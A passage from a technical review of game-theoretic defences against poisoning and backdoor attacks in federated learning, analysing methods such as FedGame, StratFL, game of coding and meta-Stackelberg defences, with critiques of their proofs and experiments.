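Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual argument for reputation. A defender acts every day, while an attacker can watch for a long time before acting, so the defender's record shows how often it takes each measure. The argument applies only to what the attacker can observe. In one of his examples, the leader's payoff is 6.5 with full commitment, 2 with none, and 3.5 when the follower can tell only some of the leader's options apart. A federated server has hundreds of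 rounds to build a record, but clients see little more than the global model and their own bans. They may learn how often the server bans accounts without learning how thorough its checks are, so the server has an incentive to make them less thorough.

Committing to a strategy can lower the server's payoff if the client doesn't observe the commitment. If the client poisons regardless, a server that audits half the time gets 3, compared with 4 if it never audits. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, found a class of games without this problem. In these games, the defender assigns guards to targets, as police do at Los Angeles airport, and the attacker picks one target. Under a mild condition on the guards' schedules, the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker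 is watching. The result often fails if the attacker can hit several targets at once, which is closer to the case of an attacker who controls many clients.

The attacker may also observe the defense only partially. In *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026), the defender has a budget for protecting some clients and commits to which ones. The attacker scouts imperfectly, forms beliefs about which clients are protected, and then picks its targets. On three simulated control tasks, planning for this response protected training better than choosing which clients to protect at random or with the bandit methods UCB and Thompson sampling.

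### FedGame: reconstructing the backdoor

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, model backdoor defence as a zero-sum Stackelberg game. In each round, the server gives every client a "genuine score" between 0 and 1 and averages the updates weighted by score. It computes the scores in three steps:

1. It averages all updates equally to get an auxiliary model, which will contain the backdoor if there is one.
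2. It searches this model for a trigger and a target class, using an existing method such as Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign most inputs to one class.
3. It adds the reconstructed trigger to its own clean images and runs each client's model on them. A client's score is 1 minus the share of these images that its model assigns to the target class.

The attacker chooses what fraction of each malicious client's data to poison, and may also adjust the trigger. Its payoff is

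(sum of malicious clients' scores) − (sum of honest clients' scores) + λ × (sum of poisoned fractions)

and the server tries to make the same quantity small. The constant λ sets how much the attacker values poisoning over a good score. A malicious client finds an approximate best response by trial. It trains a model for each poisoned fraction from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, estimates the score each would get, and picks the best total. It has to use its own trigger for these estimates because it does not know the server's reconstruction.

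The main tests ran for 200 rounds with ten clients, six of them malicious. The table gives attack success on unequal data. The floor is about 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. In the scaling attack, malicious clients enlarge their updates, and in the distributed attack they split the trigger among themselves. DeepSight clusters the clients' models and filters out suspicious ones.

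| Defence | MNIST, scaling | CIFAR-10, scaling | MNIST, distributed | CIFAR-10, distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Krum | 85.0% | 99.9% | 10.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSight | 20.0% | 99.0% | 13.2% | 80.8% |
| FLTrust | 19.6% | 99.8% | 10.2% | 74.4% |
| FedGame | 10.4% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

Krum and DeepSight need an honest majority, so they were unlikely to do well in this setting. Comparing FedGame with FLTrust is fairer, since both rely on root data. FedGame worked even when the root data came from a different domain, such as traffic signs for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack was 73.9%, compared with 80.3% for plain averaging without an attack.

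Jia and colleagues also varied the attack. Attack success was 9.7% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients replaced clean examples with poisoned ones instead of adding them, and 12.4% when they optimised the trigger's pattern. With 80% of clients malicious on MNIST, attack success was 9.8%, compared with almost 100% under FLTrust.

The tests of different λ are less informative. A client that poisons nothing has a score of about 0.9, while one that poisons everything and gets caught has a score of 0 and a payoff of λ. Jia and colleagues tried λ = 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At the two lower values, an attacker whose backdoor the server detects does best by poisoning nothing, so a low success rate is expected. A test in which the attacker did not optimise the fraction gives better evidence, and attack success there was still only 9.8%.

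They also prove a bound on how far an attack can move the global model from the one that FedGame would have trained without it. In the long run, the distance is at most

[√(2ηw(1 + ηL + 2ηw)) + 2ηrM] / [1 − √(1 − ημ + 2ηw + η²L² + 2η²Lw)]

Here η is the learning rate and r is an upper bound on the sum of the poisoned fractions over all malicious clients. The quantity w is the sum of these fractions, each weighted by the client's share in the average, multiplied by M, the largest possible gradient. L is an upper bound on how fast gradients change, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The proof requires a strongly convex loss and a small enough learning rate, and assumes that the attack changes each client's share by at most a factor of 1 ± r.

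This guarantee adds no information for the attacks in the experiments. Strong convexity and bounded gradients already keep any two models within 2M/μ of each other, with or without a defence. The theorem's bound is never below about 3.7rM/μ, so it improves on this only when r is less than about 0.54. With six malicious clients, that means poisoning less than about 9% of their data on average. The assumption about shares also excludes cases where the defence succeeds. In the experiments, the malicious clients' scores soon fell to almost zero, which the factor 1 ± r permits only if r is close to 1 or higher.

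The experiments support FedGame much more strongly than the theorem does, but they cover only attackers who vary the poisoned fraction and the trigger. The server reconstructs one trigger per round, so two attackers with different triggers and targets might be harder to stop. Jia and colleagues leave attackers with long-term goals to future work.

### StratFL: a repeated game without planning

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) uses a repeated game, in which the same players meet round after round, to model an attacker who poisons intermittently to avoid detection. In each round, the attacker picks a number a between 0 and 1 for each malicious client, which then sends (1 − 2a) times its honest gradient. The client sends its honest gradient at a = 0, zero at a = 1/2 and the negative of its honest gradient at a = 1. The server picks a weight s for each client.

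Neither side sees the other's choice. Each keeps a private validation set and infers from losses on it what the other is probably doing. The server minimises the expected loss of the new global model. The attacker maximises

expected loss − λ × expected sum of (1 − s) over its clients

The second term is the price of being noticed, since the server lowers the weight of clients it distrusts.

Twarakavi and Nadendla call the attacker the leader because the malicious updates arrive before the server sets its weights. This is the reverse of FedGame. The attacker has none of a Stackelberg leader's advantage, however, because the server never observes the attacker's move a.

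Both objectives also cover only the current round. The players carry beliefs over from earlier rounds, but neither gives up anything now for a later gain, so a repeated game can be as myopic as a bandit. Modeling an attacker who stays honest for 50 rounds to build trust and then attacks would require an objective with a longer horizon.

The formula for the server's belief appears to have the wrong sign. Twarakavi and Nadendla start from the reasonable idea that an honest client's model should have a lower loss than the previous global model, by a margin of 1%. They then define the probability that a client is compromised as the average, over the last five rounds, of

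σ(0.99 × previous global loss − client's loss)

where σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. A low loss makes this quantity larger. If the previous global loss was 1.0, a helpful client with a loss of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.55 of being compromised, and a harmful client with a loss of 1.5 gets 0.38. Their discussion of the results describes the opposite, with stronger poisoning raising the quantity and lowering the client's weight. The mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the code, because the reported weights soon separated honest from malicious clients almost correctly. Anyone implementing the method from the printed equations would need to reverse the sign.

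The experiments used ten clients for 50 rounds, with one to nine of them malicious. Twarakavi and Nadendla report a 10% improvement in accuracy over existing methods but do not specify the dataset, the method compared or the proportion of malicious clients. On MNIST, every method stayed near 99% accuracy with up to four malicious clients. With five, the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10%, while StratFL stayed above 99% with up to seven. On CIFAR-10, every method lost accuracy as the number of malicious clients grew, and StratFL lost the least.

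FLTrust did better than StratFL when attackers were a large majority. Twarakavi and Nadendla discount this because FLTrust trains on data held by the server, which they consider unrealistic in most deployments, but StratFL's server also needs 1,000 trusted images for validation. They also report that the attack was steady once the server's weights had settled, so the experiments included little of the intermittent poisoning StratFL was designed to handle.

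### Attackers who need the server to accept their input

Some attackers lose out if the server rejects what they send. In a network that pays volunteers for computation, for instance, a rejected report earns no money and has no influence. The "game of coding" builds on this incentive. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that gives the same task, such as computing a gradient, to two nodes, one of which is malicious. The server accepts the reports only if they are close enough together, and then uses their average. It first commits to the threshold in public code on a blockchain, so the attacker can see it and the server can't change it.

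A one-dimensional example shows how needing the server's acceptance limits the attacker. Suppose an honest report is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, and the server accepts two reports if they differ by at most 2, so two honest reports always pass. The attacker receives a fee plus the squared error of the average if the server accepts, and nothing otherwise. The table gives the attacker's best response.

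| Fee | Error the attacker adds | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.09 | 45% | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.33 |

Even without a fee, the attacker gains nothing from an error above 3, because the server would always reject it. With a fee of 2, the attacker adds only as much error as the server is certain to accept. Two honest nodes would produce a mean squared error of 0.17. The server thus gets a usable result even though half the nodes are malicious, a case where the median and Krum offer no guarantees.

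Better information or more accounts may not help such an attacker. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) prove that an attacker gains nothing by tailoring its error to the true result. Acceptance and squared error depend only on the errors in the reports, so the attacker could replace its tailored error distributions with their average and get the same outcome. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot see the honest nodes' errors. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali also cite an earlier result for single numbers, in which adding fake identities did not raise the attacker's equilibrium payoff.

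A loose threshold admits large errors, while a strict one makes it easy to stop the computation by sending reports that just miss the threshold. The model offers no protection against an attacker who wants only to stop the computation and does not care whether its reports are accepted.

The model also fits federated learning less well than paid computation. Honest clients disagree because their data differ, so the server would have to tolerate large differences between updates. A backdoor can do serious harm while causing only a small squared error. Small errors that point the same way also add up over many rounds, as in PoisonedFL. According to Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, a later framework called VISTA addresses this last problem by adjusting the threshold and the learning rate together over a whole training run.

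### Metrics, audits and penalties

Clients can also harm the model without meaning to attack it. If a consortium of hospitals rewards members according to a public benchmark, a member may tune its updates to the benchmark and neglect patients the benchmark leaves out. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study how the choice of metrics, disclosure, audits and penalties affects such behaviour. They measure how easily a client can raise the metric without a matching rise in real performance, and define the "price of gaming" as the share of real performance lost when clients do this.

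Penalties change a client's best response. In their model, a client's payoff is its benefit minus α times its exposure to detection, where α is the strength of the penalty. Gaming stops being worthwhile once

α ≥ (extra benefit from gaming) / (extra exposure from gaming)

If gaming brings 3 more than honest work and raises exposure by 0.2, α must be at least 15. If more accurate audits raised the difference in exposure to 0.6, the minimum α would fall to 5.

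Penalties that are too strong can also deter useful cooperation, such as members sharing calibration data in a way that sets off an audit. Kim and colleagues state that the penalty that deters cooperation is never lower than the one that stops harmful gaming, so an operator can aim for the range between them. They don't prove this, because none of their assumptions connects the two levels. If cooperation gives each member a benefit of 1 and raises exposure by 0.5, any penalty α above 2 prevents it, while stopping the gaming in the example takes an α of 15. Adjusting the penalty can't solve this problem, so the operator needs audits that distinguish gaming from cooperation.

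They recommend combining public metrics with private tests and concentrating audits on the clients with the most opportunity for gaming. They also give a simple way to allocate an audit budget that achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible detection. Rewards can complement penalties. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines a reputation system with payments for honest participation.

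### Are best-responding attackers realistic?

Many attackers know little about the defence and do not calculate a best response to it. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may act without observing the defence first or may respond badly, and that defenders generally do not know the attacker's payoffs exactly. The usual reply is that a best response is the worst case, so a defence that withstands it will also withstand less skilled attackers.

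This reply is correct for zero-sum games, where the server's best strategy to commit to also has the highest guaranteed payoff, and any mistake by the attacker can only help the server.

This approach fails when the attacker's interests differ from those the server assumes. In the audit example, the server expects a payoff of almost 9 from auditing slightly more than half the time, because it assumes that the client fears a ban. A client that does not mind losing its account poisons anyway, and the server gets just under 3. The server's best guarantee against any client is a payoff of at least 4, which it gets by never auditing. In the game of coding, too, a less rational attacker does more damage, because the good results depend on an attacker who wants the server to accept its reports.

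The worst case also covers only the attacks included in the game. StratFL's attacker can shrink or reverse honest gradients but cannot push the model in a direction it chooses, as the PoisonedFL attack does. FedGame's attacker finds its response by a coarse search, so a more capable attacker might do more harm than the tests showed.

Defending against an attacker who plays a best response lowers accuracy even when no such attacker exists. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' phone deployment, malicious clients are rare, so withstanding a majority of attackers is not worth losing six points of accuracy. An open service with weak sign-up checks has better reason to accept that loss. Game models are most useful where the operator has some basis for estimating the payoffs, as in a network that pays for accepted work. Elsewhere, the server has to prepare for several attack types at once.

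## Preparing for an attacker of unknown type

A server usually doesn't know which attack it will face or what the attacker's goals are, though knowing either would help it plan. In the meta-Stackelberg defence, which addresses this problem, the server trains a defence policy in simulation against many possible attackers and then keeps adjusting it during real training. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, from the same year, describes the first experiments. Li and colleagues combined and extended both in 2024.

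### Attack types and priors

Each malicious client has its own goal (untargeted or backdoor), method of producing malicious updates, and settings, which include the trigger, the target class and what the attacker knows about the system. The type of the whole attack is the list of these combinations across all malicious clients, so ten clients running an untargeted attack alongside five planting a backdoor count as a single type.

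The server starts with a list of possible attacker types and a prior that gives each a probability. Li and colleagues suggest listing every reported attack method and using its historical frequency as its probability, though they drew types with equal probability in their experiments. Historical frequencies are a weak guide, because an attacker who knows them can pick a method that few others have used. The real attack may also be missing from the list, in which case the defence depends on the attack resembling a listed one.

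### Why the Bayesian Stackelberg defence stays fixed

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the attacker knows its own type and the server knows only the prior. The server commits to a policy, and each type of attacker plays its best response. In a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the server's policy is the one with the highest average reward over all types:

choose θ to maximise the average over types ξ of J(θ, φ*(ξ), ξ)

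Here θ is the set of numbers that define the server's policy, such as the weights of a neural network. φ*(ξ) is the best response of an attacker of type ξ, and J is the server's expected total discounted reward.

Suppose the policy is a single clipping threshold x. When the attacker responds optimally to x, the server loses 2(x − 5)² under an untargeted attack and 0.5(x − 1)² under a backdoor attack. The prior probability is 70% for the untargeted attack and 30% for the backdoor attack, so the expected loss is 1.4(x − 5)² + 0.15(x − 1)², which is lowest at x ≈ 4.6. The server keeps this threshold throughout training, even if the attacker is planting a backdoor, for which the best threshold is 1.

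Yet the updates contain evidence about the attacker's type. Suppose a pattern appears in 60% of rounds under the backdoor attack and 20% under the untargeted one. If it appears three rounds in a row, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a backdoor from 30% to 92%, and the best threshold falls to about 2.0, but a server that has committed to 4.6 keeps its threshold there.

This results more from the kind of policy that Li and colleagues allow than from the equilibrium concept. Their server's policy takes the current global model as input, but not the history of earlier rounds. If it could use the whole history, the best policy would tighten the threshold after three warnings and would still be a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium.

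Pan and colleagues discuss a server that updates its belief about the attacker's type after each round. It multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to produce what the server observed, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The corresponding solution is called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Pan and colleagues consider it impractical here because the rescaling involves integrals over high-dimensional spaces and computing equilibria with hidden information is NP-hard even in simpler games.

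### Committing to a starting policy and an update rule

In a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, the server commits to a starting policy and a rule for updating it. The rule is usually one or more steps of gradient ascent, which change the policy in the direction that most increases the estimated reward:

updated policy = θ + η × (gradient of the server's reward, estimated from the record of play)

The server chooses θ to maximise its average reward after the update, while each type of attacker plays a best response to the updated policy. Different attacks leave different records, which move the policy in different directions without the server ever calculating the probability of a type.

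The best starting policy can differ greatly from the best fixed one. In the threshold example, let the step size η be 0.25. One step then moves the threshold to exactly 5 from any starting point under the untargeted attack, but only a quarter of the way to 1 under the backdoor attack. The best starting threshold is 1, because the loss after the step is zero under both attacks. Before the step, however, a threshold of 1 has an expected loss of 22.4, about ten times that of the best fixed threshold.

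### Training the starting policy

The server pre-trains the starting policy in a simulated federation. To get data for the simulated clients, it starts with root data (100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10) and trains a generative model to produce more. According to the main text, the root data are a random sample of the clients' data. According to an appendix, the server instead reconstructs 200 images from the clients' updates in the first 20 real rounds. If so, pre-training could not finish before real training began.

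The server makes pessimistic assumptions about what it doesn't know. In the technical report, for example, if between 10 and 40% of clients might be malicious, the server simulates an attack with 40%. To simulate backdoor attacks, it uses a neural network to generate especially effective triggers. Because the server doesn't know the real target class, the simulated attacker aims at whichever class is easiest to reach.

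Each iteration of pre-training then has five steps:

1. The server draws ten attack types from the prior.
2. For each type, it runs simulated training with the current starting policy and updates the policy against that attacker.
3. It holds the updated policy fixed and trains the attacker against it by reinforcement learning.
4. It works out how to improve the defence against the newly trained attacker.
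5. It averages these improvements over the ten types and changes the starting policy accordingly.

The experiments used 100 iterations, with simulated runs of 200 rounds for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. The simulated federation had ten clients, compared with 100 in the real one. The attackers started as versions of the planned attack by Li, Sun and Zheng and of a similar backdoor attack, both trained beforehand against standard defences.

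The procedure uses two shortcuts. First, the experiments used Reptile, a method that omits second derivatives. These are needed to calculate exactly how changing the starting policy affects the update that follows, but estimating them takes a lot of computation. Second, in step 3, the attacker trains against an updated policy that is held fixed. In the definition of the equilibrium, the attacker's behaviour also affects the record from which the server updates, so an attacker could gain by distorting the update, but the simulated attackers do not learn to do this.

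In each round the policy sets three numbers:

- the threshold for norm clipping;
- the share of values that the trimmed mean drops;
- the strength of the post-training defence, which is either NeuroClip, a method that limits how strongly neurons can respond, or pruning, which disables some of them.

The policy's input is also reduced to only the last two hidden layers of the global model. The technical report used two sets of three numbers, one for untargeted attacks and one for backdoors. A single set is more practical when the type of attack is unknown.

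### Adapting during real training

The server begins real training with the starting policy and records the models, its actions and an estimated reward for each round. It updates the policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10. Servers often wait several minutes for clients to respond, which leaves time to calculate the updates.

The reward estimate uses two new sources of information in addition to the generated images and simulated triggers. The server reconstructs rough versions of the clients' training images from their updates, and it searches the global model for a hidden trigger with Neural Cleanse, as FedGame does. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but the reconstruction still cannot work under secure aggregation.

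### Results against known attacks

The main CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients with unequal data and selected ten per round. It tested meta-RL, a simpler version of the defence that Li and colleagues pre-trained on fixed attacks. They did not train the attackers to respond to the defence, so the experiment does not test the Stackelberg part of the method.

The results cover four attacks. In IPM (inner product manipulation), malicious clients send updates that point against the honest ones. The Fang attack is the same as in earlier sections. BFL is an ordinary backdoor attack, and DBA is the distributed backdoor attack from the FedGame tests. Each cell gives the model's accuracy after 500 rounds, followed by the backdoor's success rate. A success rate of about 10% is normal without a backdoor.

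| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Clipped median | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0% | 71.4 / 10.7% | 52.8 / 12.1% | 71.0 / 10.6% | 70.5 / 10.0% |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1% | 68.3 / 10.5% | 51.7 / 12.2% | 66.6 / 9.7% | 68.6 / 6.4% |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100% | 71.5 / 100% | 52.0 / 53.4% | 71.0 / 10.6% | 71.1 / 1.4% |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2% | 70.1 / 80.5% | 49.4 / 62.6% | 66.2 / 99.5% | 67.0 / 28.4% |
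| IPM and BFL | 31.0 / 82.2% | 69.1 / 100% | 51.0 / 57.8% | 68.2 / 2.7% | 69.5 / 0.3% |
| Fang and DBA | 11.2 / 18.2% | 70.1 / 76.2% | 48.4 / 63.4% | 60.3 / 84.2% | 69.3 / 21.4% |

The learned policy was the only defence in the table that kept accuracy high and backdoor success below 30% under every attack. Under IPM and BFL together, it was only slightly better than FLTrust with NeuroClip, whose clipping range Li and colleagues had tuned by hand. They do not report how much results varied between runs, so a 1.3-point gap in accuracy means little. The two defences differed much more under the distributed backdoor, which succeeded 99.5% of the time against the tuned combination and still worked on more than a quarter of triggered inputs under the learned policy.

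In the table, FLTrust with NeuroClip has the same accuracy and backdoor success under BFL as it does without an attack, to four decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so the comparison is doubtful.

Under DBA, using a single defence with fixed settings involved a severe trade-off between accuracy and stopping the backdoor. Reducing NeuroClip's range from 6 to 1 almost eliminated the backdoor, which had succeeded 99.8% of the time, but lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 25.2%. Tightening the norm bound from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 43.9%, but also lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 36.1%.

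These comparisons don't show that the server has to change its settings during training. The learned policy combined clipping, trimming and a post-training defence, and none of the rival defences used all three. Li and colleagues did not test the best fixed values of the same three settings. If those had worked as well, the benefit would come from combining the defences and tuning them automatically.

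The pre-training set also included the individual attacks (IPM, the Fang attack, BFL and DBA), so only their combinations were new. This experiment therefore shows how well the server can handle uncertainty about which known attacks it faces.

### Trained attackers and unfamiliar attacks

The full meta-Stackelberg version was trained only against attackers that use reinforcement learning. Against an untargeted attack of this kind, it quickly reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10, according to the technical report. The version pre-trained on fixed attacks adapted slowly on MNIST and, in Li and colleagues' later tests, failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. These results are the best evidence that training against responsive attackers helps.

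But Li and colleagues trained the attackers in these tests only before the first round, against the server's starting policy. Although the attacks could react to changes in the global model, the attackers did not retrain as the server updated its policy. An attacker that kept retraining might do more damage.

The full version also did well against the Fang attack, which was not used in its pre-training. According to the technical report, once the model was close to convergence, its accuracy was less than five points below that of a defence pre-trained on fixed attacks. On MNIST, Li and colleagues measured how often backdoors succeeded after 250 rounds. CRFL, one of the comparison methods, clips the model and adds noise.

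| Backdoor attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 82.6% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| DBA | 43.9% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 89.9% | 21.0% |

Pre-training did not include BFL or DBA, so these results suggest that the defence carries over to other attack methods. However, pre-training did use pieces of the trigger that appeared in the test, which made the attacks more familiar.

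On MNIST, the defence reached accuracies of 86.9% and 87.2% against two unseen attacks, compared with 86.5% against the attack used in pre-training. Li and colleagues find this result interesting. One of the unseen attacks was the pre-training attack with one adjustable number instead of three, so it was weaker. The other was a version of the Fang attack that has access to the honest clients' updates in every round.

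Backdoors with unknown details were harder to stop. When the trigger was known but the target class was not, the server's policy sometimes defended the wrong class and the results were unstable. When the target class was known but the trigger was not, the backdoor still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training on CIFAR-10.

Reconstructing images and triggers during training improved this, and Li and colleagues report nearly 70% mitigation of the backdoor. The technical report gives the same figure for a different experiment, in which the server already knew four pieces of the real trigger, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reconstruction.

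### What each stage contributes

Li and colleagues tested pre-training and adaptation separately under IPM. The first row of the table gives the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack, for comparison.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.2% | 70.8% |
| Pre-training only | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adaptation only, from a random policy | 41.3% | 37.6% |

With both stages, the full version reached 89.5% on MNIST, and the version pre-trained on fixed attacks reached 68.6% on CIFAR-10. Without adaptation, the CIFAR-10 policy was no better than plain averaging, which scored 13.7% under the same attack. An ordinary trimmed mean, which uses no learned policy, scored 65.4%.

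Li and colleagues say pre-training alone fails because the simulation differs from real training. The threshold example suggests another possible reason. Their method selects a starting policy for its performance after an update, so the policy may perform badly without one. Either way, an operator should have a standard rule ready in case adaptation fails.

The simulated data are good enough for learning a defence but not for learning the task. A classifier trained directly on the generated images reached only 56.8% accuracy on MNIST and 38.3% on CIFAR-10.

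The quality of the root data still matters greatly. With 100 root images on MNIST, accuracy under IPM was 89.5%. It fell to 85.5% with 60 images and to 69.0% with 20 images that lacked two of the ten digits. When 70% of the root data came from one class, accuracy was 75.7%. The server could recover a missing class from clients' updates, but adaptation then took longer.

In one test, the server was given the attack method but only a rough range for the share of malicious clients. It pre-trained on the Fang attack with between 5 and 50% of clients malicious, and was then tested with 20, 30 or 40%. In all three cases it reached higher accuracy than Krum and the clipped median.

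### The premises of the theory

Li and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions about the game, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium if it runs for enough iterations with enough samples in each. The proof applies to a version that includes the second derivatives and runs until the attacker's policy has nearly converged. The experiments used Reptile with a different reinforcement learning method and ten training steps per attacker, so the theorem does not cover the tested defence.

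The server's reward must equal a negative constant times the attacker's reward, plus another constant, so that whatever helps one side hurts the other. This holds for an untargeted attacker, who wants to raise the same loss that the server wants to lower. Pan and colleagues state that it also holds for backdoors, but the rewards they define contradict this. Their server's reward depends only on the loss on clean data, so a backdoor that leaves that loss unchanged helps the attacker without reducing the server's reward.

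The technical report adds the backdoor to the server's reward, but this leaves another problem. The attacker also wants good accuracy on clean data, so a change that improves clean accuracy without affecting the backdoor benefits both sides.

**No inferior peaks.** The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires, for some positive constant μ,

(length of the gradient)² / 2μ ≥ highest possible reward − present reward

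If μ = 0.5 and the gradient has length 0.1, the reward is within 0.01 of its maximum. Under this condition, an attacker who improves its policy in small steps can't get stuck at a local peak far below the best response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition lacks a theoretical justification here and cite earlier experiments to support it. It is a strong assumption, because neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often get stuck.

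The condition as printed also conflicts with the first premise, that the two players' rewards are exactly opposed. It requires that each player's reward be at its maximum over the attacker's policies wherever its gradient with respect to the attacker's policy is zero. At the attacker's best response, both gradients are zero, so the condition implies that the server's reward is at its maximum. But because the rewards are opposed, the server's reward is at its minimum there. Both can be true only if the attacker's policy makes no difference to the server's reward. This is probably a misprint, and applying the condition to the attacker's reward alone would remove the contradiction.

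Li and colleagues assume an attacker without memory, whose policy may depend on the current global model but not on earlier rounds. They justify this by noting that most existing attacks do not use history. PoisonedFL does use it, and so does an attacker who waits a set number of rounds before poisoning.

Memory could be particularly useful to an attacker facing this defence. The server updates its policy only during the first 50 or 100 rounds, so an attacker who knew this could behave honestly until the updates stopped, leaving the server with a policy adapted to a federation that was not under attack.

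A full meta-Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist, so Pan and colleagues use a weaker condition, a first-order equilibrium. Judging by the gradients, neither side can then noticeably improve its reward with a small change in policy. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the attacker's policy is also a near-best response. The server has no such guarantee, and a very different starting policy might be much better.

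The definition of such an equilibrium requires that no small change help the server against any single type, but the proof that one exists establishes this only for the average over types. In the threshold example, 4.6 is the best fixed choice on average, but the server would do better with a higher threshold against an untargeted attacker and a lower one against a backdoor attacker.

### Does the guarantee extend to unseen attacks?

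Li and colleagues also give a bound for an attack that was not part of pre-training. The server's reward against the new attack differs from its average reward against the m training attacks by at most

2ηG² × (average distance to the training attacks) + [(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)] × (distance to their mixture)

Here G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, γ is the discount factor and H is the number of rounds. The mixture is the average of the training attacks' probability distributions. The distances are total variation distances, which measure the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They range from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

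The factor (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) is the largest total reward the server can earn if each round's reward is between 0 and 1. As the distance approaches 1, the bound therefore allows almost any difference in reward.

The distance moves closer to 1 as the horizon grows because it is measured over the record of the whole run. Suppose one attack sends a large update in half of all rounds and another in 60%, independently in each round. The distance is 0.1 for one round, about 0.69 for 100 rounds and about 0.98 for 500. An observer who sees 500 rounds can almost always tell the two attacks apart, even though they might do similar harm.

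For attacks that calculate exact updates, the bound can fail after one round. If one attack multiplies its update by 2 and another by 2.01, the two never send the same numbers from the same model, so their total variation distance is 1, however small the difference between the updates. A distance based on how an attack affects the global model would suit this problem better.

The claim that the defence works against unfamiliar attacks therefore depends on experiments, which cover only a few methods on two image datasets. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a universal defence would need a large set of training attacks, which would slow pre-training, and that generalising across such varied attacks is difficult.

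## Defences that remember, and how attackers exploit them

In the meta-Stackelberg experiments, the server adapted only early in training and kept no record of individual clients. Other defences adapt throughout training, and they differ in what they carry over between rounds. A server that only retunes a threshold, such as a clipping limit, carries nothing over, so an attacker can influence the threshold only through the current round's updates. A server that stores clients' past updates can detect attacks that are not visible in any single round, but a client can build up a good record and then abuse it. A server that learns a policy carries over estimates of which actions work, which an attacker can distort by manipulating the rewards.

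### What a rule without memory cannot see

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that small biases repeated in one direction can defeat any rule that treats each round separately. Such a rule gives the same result if clients swap updates within a round, so its result does not depend on whether odd updates come from the same client every time or from different ones.

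Suppose that in every round about a tenth of the updates equal 1 and the rest equal 0. If all clients are honest and each comes across a rare kind of example in a tenth of its rounds, the right answer is 0.1. If the same tenth of the clients are malicious and always send 1, the right answer is 0. A single round looks the same in both cases, so no memoryless rule can be right in both. The median, for example, always returns 0, and the mean always returns about 0.1. A record of 100 rounds distinguishes the two cases, because in the first every client has sent about ten 1s, while in the second the malicious clients have each sent 100 and the others none.

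For some training problems, the theorem gives a lower bound on the remaining error that is proportional to δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. It requires at least 4(1 + ln t) malicious clients for t rounds, or 29 for 500 rounds, so it does not directly apply to a federation of ten hospitals.

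### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each client send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient g:

m(t) = (1 − β) × g(t) + β × m(t − 1)

The constant β is between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, or ten rounds for β = 0.9. Averaging cancels most of the random noise but leaves a constant bias intact. Suppose honest gradients vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client always sends a value that is 1 too low. In a single round this looks ordinary. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of honest momentum falls to √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23, so the malicious client's momentum is 4.4 standard deviations from the right value. In the one-parameter example, pushing in a constant direction was more effective than pushing randomly by exactly this factor,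 so consistency makes such an attack both more effective and easier to detect.

The server combines the momenta by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's aggregate v and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) × sum over clients of (m − v) × min(1, τ / |m − v|)

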